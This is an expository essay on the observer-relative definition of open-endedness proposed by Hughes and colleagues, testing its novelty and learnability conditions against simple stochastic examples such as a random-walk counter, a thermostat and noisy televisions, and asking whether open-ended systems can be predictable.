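# Novelty defined as unpredictability to an observer: can an open-ended system be predictable?

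## Open-ended systems, observers and prediction

An open-ended process keeps producing new and interesting things, with no evident end. The term comes from the study of evolution, particularly from artificial life, a field whose researchers build lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media. Biological evolution is the standard case. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, describe about 4 billion years of ongoing novelty and cite an estimate of about a trillion species of microbe alone. As far as anyone knows, the same physical, chemical and biological mechanisms are still at work, so most scientists expect the novelty to continue. Any real biosphere is finite, however, so *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) uses the more careful phrase "effectively open-ended".

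Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, contrast life on Earth with ordinary machine learning programs, which end once they solve their problem or get stuck. Life looks more like a single run of an algorithm that has never returned a final answer but has produced photosynthesis, the flight of birds and the human brain.

Human technology shows a similar pattern. Inventors build on earlier inventions, and Packard and colleagues treat the stream of patents as an open-ended process, although patents do not reproduce or mutate as organisms do. A third example is AlphaGo, a program that DeepMind trained to play Go, largely through games against itself. Training produces a sequence of policies, which are rules for choosing a move in any position. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and colleagues count this sequence as open-ended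 for human experts. After enough training, AlphaGo made moves that professionals would rarely choose, and won with them. People who study its play do better against it, but further training produces policies that beat those people too.

AI researchers want open-endedness for several reasons. Stanley and colleagues hope for an endless supply of new designs, music and algorithms. They add that an open-ended process has already produced human intelligence, so another might produce artificial intelligence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on training methods, argues that agents trained on a never-ending stream of new challenges cope better with unfamiliar tasks and partners than agents trained on a fixed, hand-made set. Hughes and colleagues argue that developers may run short of good training text, and that a system must eventually discover things no existing dataset contains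 if it is to surpass people. Interest has since spread to self-improving agents and automated science, as *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) notes.

### From "interesting" to an observer

The weak spot in the informal idea is the word "interesting". Newness alone is easy to produce. Packard and colleagues describe a very simple model, due to Arend Hintze, that generates new entities for as long as it runs. The entities all differ, but they are statistically much the same, and few people would call the model creative. Objective measures have also had problems. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed a set of "activity statistics" for evolving systems, and Geb, an artificial world by Alastair Channon, later passed the hardest of Bedau's tests. Stanley and colleagues report that this satisfied hardly anyone, because people watching such worlds saw creatures learn to chase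 one another and little else.

One way around this is to include an observer. Bedau and others tried something similar in a study of patents, which Packard and colleagues summarise. A learning algorithm runs alongside the stream of patents, and a new structure counts as interesting if it is statistically strong enough for the algorithm to detect. Hughes and colleagues generalise this approach by defining open-endedness relative to an observer and measuring novelty by how badly that observer predicts. They present their definition as a formal version of Lisa Soros's remark that people who watch an open-ended system will be "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

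Other definitions exist, and researchers have not settled on one. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* says that the field does not yet have any rigorous definition. Still, the definition proposed by Hughes and colleagues is widely used in AI research, and its terms make the questions about prediction easier to state.

A *system* is whatever produces the sequence under study, such as a training run, an evolving population or a research laboratory. An *artifact* is one item in that sequence, such as a policy, a design or a proof. An *observer* is a human or machine that learns a *model* of the system from the artifacts seen so far, predicts later ones, and scores its predictions with a fixed measure of error, the *loss*.

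Hughes and colleagues illustrate these terms with a laboratory that publishes papers and a research student in the same field who reads them at another laboratory. The laboratory is the system, each paper is an artifact and the student is the observer. Suppose that the student has read the first ten papers. If she tries to guess what the eleventh will contain, she is predicting one step ahead; if she tries to guess the thirtieth, she is predicting twenty steps ahead. The number of steps between the last artifact seen and the artifact to be predicted is the *horizon*. In symbols, if *t* is the last artifact seen and *T* the one to be predicted, the horizon is *T* − *t*, and ℓ(*t*, *T*) stands for the observer's loss on that prediction. (Hughes and colleagues also speak of a "time horizon", but they mean by it the whole stretch of time over which an observer watches.)

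For Hughes and colleagues, the old word "interesting" refers to the features of an artifact that the observer's loss takes into account. The student does not care which font the laboratory uses, so a wrong guess about the font adds nothing to her loss, whereas a wrong guess about the method adds a good deal. They require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise the student could make up her own line of research without reading the papers and call the laboratory open-ended on that basis.

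### What a surprise costs

The best-known measure of error for forecasts that come as probabilities is *log loss*. The observer spreads probability over the artifacts that might come next. One of them appears, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to that one. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

log loss = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

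A program produces one bridge design a day, and an observer assigns probabilities to the possible designs beforehand. The surprisal of the design that appears is −log₂ of the probability the observer gave it. If the observer gave Monday's design a probability of 1/2, its surprisal is 1 bit. If they gave Tuesday's design 1/8, its surprisal is 3 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. The surprisal is zero if the observer was certain of the right design, and infinite if they had ruled it out.

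Bits are a natural unit here because log loss also measures length. *Ranking LLMs by compression* (2024) explains that a language model's losses over a sequence add up to the number of bits that an ideal code, built from the model's probabilities, uses to record the sequence. The observer of the bridges gave the two designs together a probability of 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16, so a record of both takes 1 + 3 = 4 bits, and a better predictor would need fewer.

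Monday and Tuesday alone don't show that the designs are getting harder to predict, because Tuesday may have been a fluke. The definition uses the *expected loss*, which is the observer's average prediction error on a given future artifact after seeing the artifacts up to a given time. Hughes and colleagues explain the average by imagining identical copies of the system. With the bridge program, we could start many copies, let the observer watch each one up to Monday, record the loss on Tuesday's design in every copy, and take the mean. This experiment is practical for a program, but life on Earth has run only once, so we can reason about its expected loss but not measure it this way.

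An observer's expected loss comes from both chance and errors in the observer's model. Suppose that on a given day the program produces an arch with probability 3/4 and a suspension bridge with probability 1/4. An observer who forecasts with these probabilities has an expected loss of about 0.81 bits. No forecast made without further information can do better, because the remaining loss is due to chance. An observer who swaps the two probabilities has an expected loss of about 1.60 bits. The difference of about 0.79 bits comes from the observer's bad model, and more experience with the program could reduce it.

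A high loss does not necessarily mean that the observer was mistaken. *Predictive Self-Entropy in Dirichlet Universal Coding* (2026), a mathematical paper on sequential forecasting, distinguishes a forecaster's actual loss from the uncertainty in the forecast before the outcome is known. An observer who gives a probability of 1/8 to each of eight designs has 3 bits of uncertainty beforehand and a loss of 3 bits whichever design appears. Another observer gives 7/8 to one design and 1/8 to a second, and the second appears. This observer's loss is also 3 bits, but the uncertainty beforehand was only about half a bit, so only this observer had reason to be surprised.

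### True by definition and true of the world

Because novelty in this sense depends on an observer's errors, some sentences about novelty and prediction will be true simply because of how the word is defined. Philosophers have long distinguished such sentences from those whose truth also depends on facts about the world. "Bachelors are unmarried" is true because of what its words mean, so nobody needs to survey bachelors to confirm it. Somebody does have to look to find out whether a particular bachelor is wearing a grey suit, the contrasting example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) makes the same contrast with "Pediatricians are doctors" and "Pediatricians are rich". A claim like the one about being rich is substantive, meaning that it could be false and evidence could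 show that it is.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine and his followers doubted that there is a real line between the two kinds of sentence in ordinary language. Their doubt matters less for a technical term defined by a formula, because one can usually check whether a sentence follows from the formula and the rules of logic without taking a view on what English words mean in general.

A stipulative definition assigns a meaning to a term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) requires such definitions to be conservative, meaning that they must not allow anyone to establish essentially new claims in the existing language. Nobody should be able to learn something about the moon by deciding how to use a word. When the International Astronomical Union adopted a new definition of "planet" in 2006, the number of planets fell from nine to eight, but Pluto's orbit did not change.

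Hughes and colleagues want their definition of open-endedness to include the systems that people already regard as open-ended and exclude those they do not, and they test it against examples of both. That makes it what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, a definition that respects the central uses of a term and leaves the writer free to decide the others. One can criticise an explication for serving its purpose badly, but like any definition, it cannot settle how a particular machine will behave.

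Whether a given system meets the definition is therefore an empirical question. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learns to solve a very wide range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. They count it as open-ended for a human observer, but only for a time, because experimental results show that the novelty begins to level off after about a month of training. They used the definition to decide what to look for, and it would have been just as good if the novelty had lasted a year.

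Technical terms that are also everyday words tend to cause confusion. In physics, a porter who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it, by the definition of work, but no one infers that the porter won't get tired. "Novel" and "unpredictable" also have everyday meanings, and it takes some care to notice when an argument has shifted from the defined sense to the everyday one.

### Two questions about predictability

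Roughly, Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended for an observer if its artifacts become easier to predict as the observer sees more of them, but later artifacts are increasingly hard to predict from what the observer knew at any fixed moment. Because this definition explains novelty as a failure of prediction, "predictable open-endedness" might seem a contradiction in terms, like "married bachelor". But people who speak of a conflict between creativity and predictability often seem to be describing how creative systems behave, and that description could be false of some or all of them.

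The definition applies to one observer at a time, with that observer's memory, computing power and model. It leaves open whether another observer, with more information or a better model, could predict what the first cannot. If "predictable open-endedness" is a contradiction, logic alone should be enough to show it. But finding out what a second observer could forecast about an actual training run probably requires trying.

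Both questions matter outside philosophy because arguments about safety now draw on the definition. Hughes and colleagues themselves describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design". Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the definition and conclude that unpredictability is "structurally part of" open-ended AI, which makes it harder to judge whether its future products will be safe. If that conclusion follows from the definition, a developer who wants foreseeable behaviour has to give up open-endedness, and better forecasting tools will not help. If it does not follow, how much the people in charge of such a system can foresee has to be measured, and better forecasting tools may be worth paying for.

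## What the novelty and learnability definition says

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended for an observer if and only if its sequence of artifacts is both novel and learnable. They give each of these words an exact meaning with an inequality between expected losses. As before, ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the observer's loss on artifact *T* after seeing the artifacts up to *t*, and E stands for the average over the system's randomness. The *novelty condition* is:

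for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T′* > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

In words: stop the observer's learning at any moment and pick any later artifact. Somewhere beyond it there is another artifact on which this observer, still knowing only what they knew at that moment, has a higher expected loss. The *learnability condition* is:

for every *T* and every *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

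In words: pick any artifact and any two moments before it. The observer's expected loss on that artifact is lower at the later moment.

The novelty condition freezes the observer's knowledge at one point in time, which is easy to overlook. Hughes and colleagues compare this to the economist George Shackle's idea of potential surprise, which is how surprised people would be by an outcome if they still saw the world as they do today. Their example is a physics student who knows only Newtonian mechanics and would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and contemporary particle physics harder still. A student who had kept up with the subject might find each new step no harder to predict than the last.

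The expected losses can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each moment at which the observer stops learning and a column for each artifact. The novelty condition is that no row has a largest entry. Losses may rise and fall along a row, and a thousand easy-to-predict artifacts may follow a hard one, as long as a harder one eventually appears.

The learnability condition requires the numbers in each column to fall at every step down, so every artifact must help the observer, at least slightly, to predict every later one. Hughes and colleagues themselves call this condition "rather strict". If a laboratory's eleventh paper only corrects the spelling of a name, and reading it doesn't improve a student's prediction of the five-hundredth, the laboratory is not learnable for that student.

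Sheth and colleagues use the same two inequalities in different notation. Their only change is to average over randomness in the observer as well as in the system. This matters if, for instance, the observer is a neural network whose training starts from random settings.

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) proposed an earlier, looser definition, in which an open-ended process produces, from time to time and forever, elements that an observer considers novel. Hughes and colleagues keep the observer but define novelty as the observer's failure to predict. They see it as an advantage that their definition can exclude systems like television white noise, which keeps producing new but uninteresting images.

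### Different observers, different windows of time

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a system that designs aircraft to show how open-endedness depends on the observer. A mouse might find the designs novel but could never learn the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them novel and can learn from them, so the system is open-ended for the student. A superintelligent alien who knows all about aircraft can understand every design but finds none of them novel.

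Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. Suppose that someone reads Wikipedia articles in order of increasing difficulty. Every now and then an article is harder to predict than any before it, and what the reader already knows helps with the next one. Earlier reading stops helping when the reader's memory is full. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule, so a longer history no longer lowers the loss, and the learnability condition fails. If the reader sticks to a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, the novelty condition fails instead once they have understood every article on it.

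For this reason, Hughes and colleagues distinguish finite from infinite open-endedness. A system is finitely open-ended for an observer if the conditions hold within some limited window of time, and infinitely open-ended if they hold in every window, however long. Strictly, the last artifact in a finite window has no successor inside it, so the definition has to exempt that artifact or allow the harder one to fall outside the window. AdA, which produces novelty for about a month, is finitely open-ended.

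### Two televisions

Hughes and colleagues describe two television sets to show that neither condition is enough alone. The first shows uniform random noise. Suppose it shows one of 256 pictures at a time, all equally likely and independent of one another. An observer who at first wrongly expects some pictures more than others will predict better with experience, and the expected log loss will fall towards 8 bits, so the television is learnable. But once the observer's model matches the true distribution, nothing is left to discover, and the television is no longer novel.

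The novelty condition fails sooner than this account suggests. All the pictures come from the same distribution. An observer who stops learning and makes the same forecast for every later picture therefore has the same expected loss across the whole row of the grid, even if the observer's model is still very bad.

The second television also shows noise, but a remote control occasionally switches it to a new, arbitrary distribution. Hughes and colleagues say the observer may experience novelty whenever the channel changes, but the system is not learnable because the old channels are uncorrelated with the next one. They are right about learnability if the channel changes after every tenth picture. Nothing in the first twenty pictures helps predict the twenty-fifth, so an observer who has seen fifteen pictures predicts it no better than one who has seen five.

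### A counter and a coin

Both inequalities are also explained in words. Hughes and colleagues write that a system displays novelty if its artifacts become "increasingly unpredictable" relative to the observer's model at a fixed time, and Sheth and colleagues write "progressively less predictable". Very simple systems can test whether the formula matches this wording. Arend Hintze made a similar move in artificial life when he claimed that a simple evolving program meets all the requirements researchers had proposed for open-ended evolution. Taylor (2020) discusses his claim in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*.

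The two systems below are textbook processes from probability theory. Neither comes from a published critique of the definition, but readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

A counter starts at zero. At each step someone tosses a fair coin and moves the counter up by 1 for heads or down by 1 for tails. Each position of the counter is an artifact. The observer knows exactly how the system works and measures loss as the squared difference between the forecast and the actual position. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the best forecast of any future position is the present one. Each toss adds 1 to the expected loss, so a forecast made at step *t* of the position at step *T* has an expected loss of *T* − *t*.

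| Positions seen | Expected loss on position 110 | On position 200 | On position 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 190 | 990 |
| 50 | 60 | 150 | 950 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 900 |

The numbers increase along every row, so the novelty condition holds. They decrease down every column, so the learnability condition also holds. The counter is therefore infinitely open-ended for this observer under the definition.

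But the next position never gets harder to predict, because the expected loss one step ahead is 1 however long the counter has been running. The counter is "increasingly unpredictable" only in the sense that its distant future is harder to predict than its near future, which is true of most things.

The result also holds without squared error. With log loss, the observer's expected loss is 1 bit at a horizon of one step, 1.5 bits at two steps, about 1.81 at three and about 2.03 at four, and it keeps rising. But if the artifacts are the coin tosses rather than the positions they lead to, the expected loss is 1 bit at every horizon and both conditions fail, even though the list of tosses and the list of positions can each be worked out from the other. The observer has to fix the loss in advance, but someone also has to choose what counts as an artifact, and here that choice determines whether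 the conditions hold.

### A room where nothing happens

A defender of the definition could reply that the counter does produce something new, because it keeps reaching heights it has never reached before. The next example is a system that does not do even this.

A thermostat controls the temperature of a room. Every hour, the difference between the actual temperature and the setting, measured in some convenient unit, halves, and a random draught pushes the temperature up or down. Each difference is therefore half the last one plus noise with a variance of 0.75. For simplicity, the draught here is a coin toss that adds or subtracts about 0.87. If the difference starts between −1.73 and +1.73, it always stays in that range.

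The observer again knows all this. The best forecast for the next hour is half the present value, for the hour after that a quarter, and so on, until it is practically zero. The expected squared error at a horizon of *h* hours is

0.75 × (1 + ¼ + … + (¼)^(*h*−1)) = 1 − (¼)^*h*

which is 0.75 after one hour, about 0.94 after two and about 0.98 after three. It never reaches 1. Each number is higher than the one before, so there is always a later artifact with a higher expected loss and the novelty condition holds. Looking at the thermometer again always lowers the expected loss on any given future reading, so the learnability condition holds too. But the room will do nothing next year that it has not done this week. At a horizon of ten hours the expected loss is already within a millionth of its limit. The system still satisfies the definition because a strict inequality has no minimum size.

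In both the counter and the room, the expected loss depends only on the horizon, which explains why they pass. If such a system meets the learnability condition, its loss must rise with the horizon, because a more recent observation is always better than an older one. A later artifact is then always harder to predict, so the system also meets the novelty condition, which therefore excludes no further systems of this kind. Many ordinary processes behave at least roughly this way, including the length of a queue and the water level in a tank.

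This also affects the second television. Suppose that the channel has a one in ten chance of changing before each picture, instead of changing after every tenth picture. For simplicity, let each channel be a blank screen whose brightness is drawn from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The present brightness helps predict future brightness, because the channel may not have changed, but it helps less as the horizon grows. The expected squared error of the best forecast is 1 − 0.81^*h*, which is 0.19 at one step, 0.34 at two and 0.47 at three. Both conditions hold, so a system that Hughes and colleagues present as a clear negative example becomes open-ended if the switches are randomly timed, although the new channels are no more connected to the old ones than before.

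Hughes and colleagues infer from the first television example that contemporary foundation models, meaning large AI models trained on broad, fixed datasets, are not open-ended for any observer who can model the training data. The inference works if the artifacts are independent samples from one distribution, but not if each artifact continues the last. When a model writes a serial, the first ten chapters are usually a better guide to the eleventh than to the thirtieth, even if the model never changes. Hughes and colleagues partly concede this when they note that a model's dependence on context "breaks the logic" of their argument, but they have in mind a model that recombines ideas with help from some outside test of validity, which is much more than the inequalities require.

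### Does the average remove chance?

Hughes and colleagues argue that their definition excludes mere noise. They distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from errors in the observer's model, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the system itself. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a paper on exploration by AI agents, describes aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that even infinite data cannot reduce. Once the observer has learned the noisy television's distribution, Hughes and colleagues write, only aleatoric uncertainty is left, and taking the expectation "collapses" it.

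This is right in one sense, because the expectation removes the luck of any particular run. But it does not remove the loss that chance causes. The average loss on the noisy television is still 8 bits. The television fails the novelty condition because that loss is the same at every horizon, so no artifact is harder to predict than any other. If the amount of chance varies with the horizon, the average loss will too. In the counter, the observer knows the odds exactly and has no epistemic uncertainty about how the system works. All of the expected loss comes from coin tosses that have not happened yet, which is enough to satisfy the novelty condition.

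The same examples count against a looser description in the paper's appendix, where Hughes and colleagues suggest, "somewhat imprecisely", that an open-ended system is one that produces Knightian uncertainty in an observer who is learning. Knightian uncertainty is ignorance that one cannot express in probabilities. The observer of the counter has no such uncertainty about its position, because the observer can calculate the probability of every position at every future step.

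### Compression and probability

Hughes and colleagues offer two variants of the definition. In one, the observer compresses artifacts instead of predicting them, turning each into a string of zeros and ones with a code based on the history so far. A system is novel if, whenever the code is fixed, every later artifact is followed by another that needs a longer string under that code. It is learnable if a longer history always shortens the string for a given artifact. They conjecture that this variant is equivalent to the original definition under appropriate conditions.

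Although log loss is a code length, the compression version differs from the original definition because it contains no averages. Suppose the counter stands at 0 after step 10, at 2 after step 12 and at 0 again after step 14. After step 10, an observer gives the position at step 14 a probability of 6/16, so its ideal string is about 1.4 bits long. After step 12, the probability is only 1/4 and the string is 2 bits long. The longer history makes the artifact harder to compress. Practically every run of the counter contains such an episode, so the counter satisfies the original definition but fails the compression version. Any conditions that make the two equivalent must restore the average or exclude chance.

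The code may also be lossy, reproducing the artifact only to within some permitted error. A rate-distortion curve shows the smallest number of bits needed for each permitted error. On this version, later artifacts must have higher curves when the history is fixed, and the curve for a given artifact must fall as the history grows. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether this must hold at every point of the curve or only on average. The room meets the definition either way. If the draughts follow a normal distribution with the same variance, the standard formula gives the smallest possible error with *R* bits as (1 − (¼)^*h*) × (¼)^*R*, which keeps increasing as the horizon *h* grows, for every *R*.

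The other variant is about learnability. Hughes and colleagues describe it as weaker and more practical, since it does not require the loss to fall every time. It only has to be unlikely, with a probability below some small number δ, that a longer history gives a loss as high as or higher than a shorter one:

P(ℓ(*t′*, *T*) ≥ ℓ(*t*, *T*)) < δ

This condition is not weaker than the original. Suppose one observer has seen ten positions of the counter, another has seen eleven, and both forecast position 110. The extra toss moves the second observer's forecast by 1, and is equally likely to move it towards the counter's eventual position or away from it. The longer history therefore gives the worse forecast exactly half the time, though it is still better on average because the gains are slightly larger than the losses. The counter satisfies the original condition but fails this one unless δ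 is more than one half.

That might exclude the counter, but it would probably also exclude most systems in which chance plays a large part. These include many laboratories, because one more paper rarely makes it reliably easier to guess what a group will publish in ten years. Hughes and colleagues mention that δ could depend on *t*, *t′* and *T*, and some such dependence seems unavoidable.

### Can the definition be repaired?

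Requiring the frozen observer's expected loss to eventually exceed every limit would exclude the room, where the expected loss never reaches 1, but it wouldn't exclude the counter or restore the gloss. Suppose the counter's *n*th step has size 1/√*n*. The expected squared error one step ahead is then 1/2 for the second step, 1/3 for the third and 1/100 for the hundredth, so the next artifact becomes steadily easier to predict. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the expected loss on distant artifacts still grows beyond any bound, and both original conditions still hold.

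The repair also excludes too much. Someone who watches an agent like AdA might try to predict what share of a set of tasks it will solve. The error can never be more than 1, so no agent could be open-ended for this observer, whatever it learned to do. It also makes the verdict depend on trivial details, such as how precisely the observer predicts the room's temperature. If the observer uses log loss and predicts the exact temperature, the coin-toss draughts lead to 2^*h* equally likely values after *h* hours, so the expected loss is *h* bits, which grows without limit. If the observer rounds to two decimal places, there are only about 350 possible values, and the expected loss for an observer who knows the system stays below 9 bits.

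*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* supports the same conclusion, although its results concern rewards rather than losses. The paper studies bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it does not know. If there are finitely many actions and no noise, a single try can reveal a reward to infinitely many decimal places, which is an infinite amount of information. But the agent only needs enough information to pick one action from a finite list, so the paper does not count the problem as open-ended. It does count another problem as open-ended, even though the rewards there are only ever 0 or 1. The size of the score therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a problem is open-ended.

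A more promising fix is to count only the error above that of the best possible predictor. Hughes and colleagues come close to this when they note that in practice one can only estimate the expectation, and suggest that subtracting an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty from the loss may help. The method they cite comes from work on curious AI agents, which earn a reward for visiting places where they predict badly and so tend to get stuck in front of anything random.

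In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) train a network to predict what will happen next and how far off that prediction is likely to be because of chance. They subtract this expected error from the reward. In one test, the network saw pairs of handwritten digits. Each 0 was followed by the identical image, and each 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary network kept earning a much larger reward for the random pairs, while the new network's rewards for the two kinds of pair became equal. In a maze-like world with a noisy television that the agent could switch on, an agent using the new method explored widely, but an ordinary curious agent did not.

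With this repair, the definition excludes both the counter and the room. Their observers already know how the systems work, so they predict as well as possible and have no excess error at any horizon. The repair also means that no system can be open-ended for an observer who knows its probabilities. This seems acceptable, since Hughes and colleagues already say something similar about an oracle that knows the perfect strategy for Go.

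Very dull systems can still satisfy the novelty and learnability conditions, even with both repairs in place. One example is a counter that moves at each step by a fixed amount, unknown to the observer, plus random noise with a variance of 1. That amount is the only thing anyone could ever learn about how the counter works. The observer estimates it from the average movement so far, and a small error in the estimate adds up over a long forecast. When the observer has seen *t* steps and forecasts the position at step *T*, the expected squared error exceeds that of someone who knows the true amount by (*T* − *t*)²/*t*. For position 110, this excess is 1,000 after 10 steps and 1 after 100 steps. The counter meets the conditions because the excess grows without limit as *T* increases for a fixed *t*, and falls as *t* increases for a fixed *T*.

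Excess error also depends on who counts as the best possible predictor. Suppose a cryptographic program generates the noisy television's apparently random pictures from a short secret key. A predictor with unlimited computing power could work out the key and then predict every picture, so an ordinary observer would always have 8 bits of excess error compared with it. But no realistic predictor could do better than 8 bits, so the observer would have no excess error compared with the best realistic one.

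*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives a reason to prefer the realistic standard. It considers an observer with a fixed amount of computing time, and divides the information in some data into what looks random to that observer and the structure the observer could extract, which it calls epiplexity. Uniform noise has a lot of random-looking information and hardly any epiplexity, because a very simple model describes it as well as any model can.

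One could therefore drop prediction error and require that the observer keep finding more structure. The counter with one unknown number would still meet this requirement, because there is always another decimal place to estimate, but the observer gains only about half a bit each time the history doubles in length. A condition on the rate of gain would exclude it. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* has a condition of this type, but for a different reason. It argues that novelty and learnability, as used in the definition by Hughes and colleagues, do not show whether an agent is getting better at anything, because an agent could keep producing novel and learnable policies without gaining any information that improves its performance. The paper counts an environment as open-ended only if some agent in it can keep earning rewards for which the required information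 about the environment grows in proportion to time.

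## Whether one observer can find a system both open-ended and predictable

Whether a system can be both open-ended and predictable for the same observer depends on what "predictable" means. The novelty condition fails only if, at some moment, one of the artifacts still to come is the hardest to predict, or ties for hardest. A sense of "predictable" therefore contradicts the condition only if it implies that such an artifact exists, and most ordinary senses don't. In the table, a coarse property is a feature of an artifact that leaves most of its detail open, and the last column also requires the frozen observer's expected loss to eventually exceed every limit.

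| Sense of "predictable" | Novelty condition as written | With losses that exceed every limit |
|---|---|---|
| No loss on any future artifact | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| A loss that never rises with the horizon | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| A loss that stays below some tolerance for ever | Consistent | Contradiction |
| A good forecast of the next artifact | Consistent | Consistent |
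| A best guess that is usually right | Consistent | Consistent |
| Correct probabilities | Consistent | Consistent |
| Certainty about a coarse property | Consistent | Consistent |

The two contradictions in the middle column are simple to show. If the expected loss is zero on every future artifact, none is harder to predict than another. If the loss never rises with the horizon, no later artifact is harder to predict than the next one.

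The learnability condition also limits predictability, because it requires every new artifact to lower the observer's expected loss on every later one. Neither squared error nor log loss can fall below zero, so the expected loss on any artifact two or more steps away must be above zero. The observer therefore cannot predict that artifact with certainty.

People who call a process predictable usually mean that their errors are small enough for their purposes. A heating engineer who accepts an expected squared error of 1 would call the thermostat's room predictable, since the expected error stays below 1 at every horizon. The room can be predictable in this sense and still meet both conditions, because an error can keep rising without ever crossing a given threshold. With weaker draughts, the room would satisfy a stricter engineer too. Sheth and colleagues also use a tolerance when they count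 an artifact as acceptably safe if the observer's estimate of its harm stays below a threshold.

### The next artifact and the best guess

An observer can even find a system open-ended while always being certain of the next artifact. Suppose the operator of the counter that moves up or down by 1 on each coin toss makes each toss a day early and posts the result beside the counter. An observer who cares only about the counter's position then always knows tomorrow's position. The expected squared error in predicting the position *h* days ahead is *h* − 1. This error rises with the horizon and falls for any given day as that day approaches, so the system meets both conditions for open-endedness.

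An observer can also be right nearly all the time about the distant future. Suppose a program draws one bridge a day, tosses a coin and prints the result in the corner of the drawing. Each day there is a 99% chance that it draws a standard arch. Otherwise it builds a design from the full list of tosses so far, with a different design for every possible list. The observer knows all this, and their log loss is measured only on the design, not on the printed toss. For the design *h* days ahead, the expected loss is about 0.08 + 0.01*h* bits, or about 1.1 bits at 100 days and 10.1 bits at 1,000. The loss grows without limit because the number of possible exceptions doubles with each extra day, so each one gets a smaller share of the remaining 1%. But an observer who guesses "standard arch" for any date, however distant, will be right 99% of the time.

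Sheth and colleagues restate the novelty condition in terms of probability. They assume that a lower loss goes with a higher probability for what happens, and infer that there are always later artifacts to which the observer on average gives a lower probability. This doesn't follow, because the average log loss and the average probability can both rise. Suppose that a well-informed observer gives each of four designs a probability of 25% for Monday. The expected log loss is 2 bits, and the average probability given to the design that appears is 25%. For Tuesday, the observer gives one design 60% and divides the other 40% equally among 32 more. The expected log loss rises to about 2.97 bits, but the average probability given to the design that appears also rises, to 36.5%.

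### The odds and the outline

The original counter illustrates the last two rows of the table when the observer has no advance notice of the tosses. Suppose the observer knows that the coin is fair and wants to predict the counter's position 100 steps from now. The most likely position is the present one, but its probability is only 8%. The observer does know the correct probability of each of the 101 possible positions. They also know that the counter will be an even number of units from where it is now, because each step switches that distance between even and odd. It cannot be more than 100 units away, and it will be within 20 with a probability of about 96%. At 10,000 steps, the chance of finding the counter where it is now falls to 0.8%, but the observer is still certain that the distance will be even.

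The counter is open-ended under the definition as written, even for an observer who knows the correct probabilities. It would not be open-ended for that observer under the proposal to count only error above that of the best possible predictor, because someone who knows the correct probabilities makes no such excess error.

Coarse properties vary a good deal in how predictable they are, and some forecasts become less certain with time while others become more certain. The chance that the counter will be within 20 of its present position falls from 96% at 100 steps to about 49% at 1,000 and 17% at 10,000. But the chance that it will have reached 20 above its present position at least once rises from about 5% within 100 steps to 84% within 10,000, and it approaches certainty. The same is true of any fixed limit, so an observer can be practically sure that the counter will eventually pass it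 without knowing where the counter will be at any given step.

A system can be open-ended for an observer who is certain about one of its coarse properties only if the loss also measures something else. If the loss measured only whether the counter's position was even or odd, the expected loss would be zero at every horizon, and the counter would not be open-ended for that observer.

### How much surprise an observer can foresee

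An observer who finds a system open-ended will keep meeting artifacts that were hard to predict. With log loss, splitting the expected loss into two parts shows whether the observer can know this in advance.

Let *p*(*x*) be the actual probability of an artifact *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the observer gives it. The observer pays −log₂ *q*(*x*) whenever *x* appears. This equals −log₂ *p*(*x*) plus log₂(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)), so averaging over all the artifacts that might appear gives:

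expected log loss = Σ *p*(*x*) × (−log₂ *p*(*x*)) + Σ *p*(*x*) × log₂(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

The first sum is the *entropy* of the true distribution, the loss that remains even when the observer knows the true probabilities. The second is the *divergence* between the true distribution and the observer's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. When an observer of the bridge program swapped the probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, the entropy was 0.81 bits and the divergence was 0.79 bits.

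To estimate their own future loss, observers have to use their own probabilities in place of the true ones. Replacing *p* with *q* throughout turns the first sum into the entropy of the observer's forecast and makes the second sum zero. Observers therefore expect loss from chance but none from having the wrong distribution.

This does no harm if the observer is *calibrated*, which means that outcomes they give a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A calibrated observer's average loss equals the loss they expect. If it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, the forecaster's expected and actual average losses are both 0.88 bits a day. An observer who knows the counter's odds expects to lose about 4.4 bits on the position 100 steps ahead and 7.7 bits on the position 10,000 steps ahead. This observer can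 see in advance that the loss will keep rising with the horizon, and so can know that the counter is open-ended for them.

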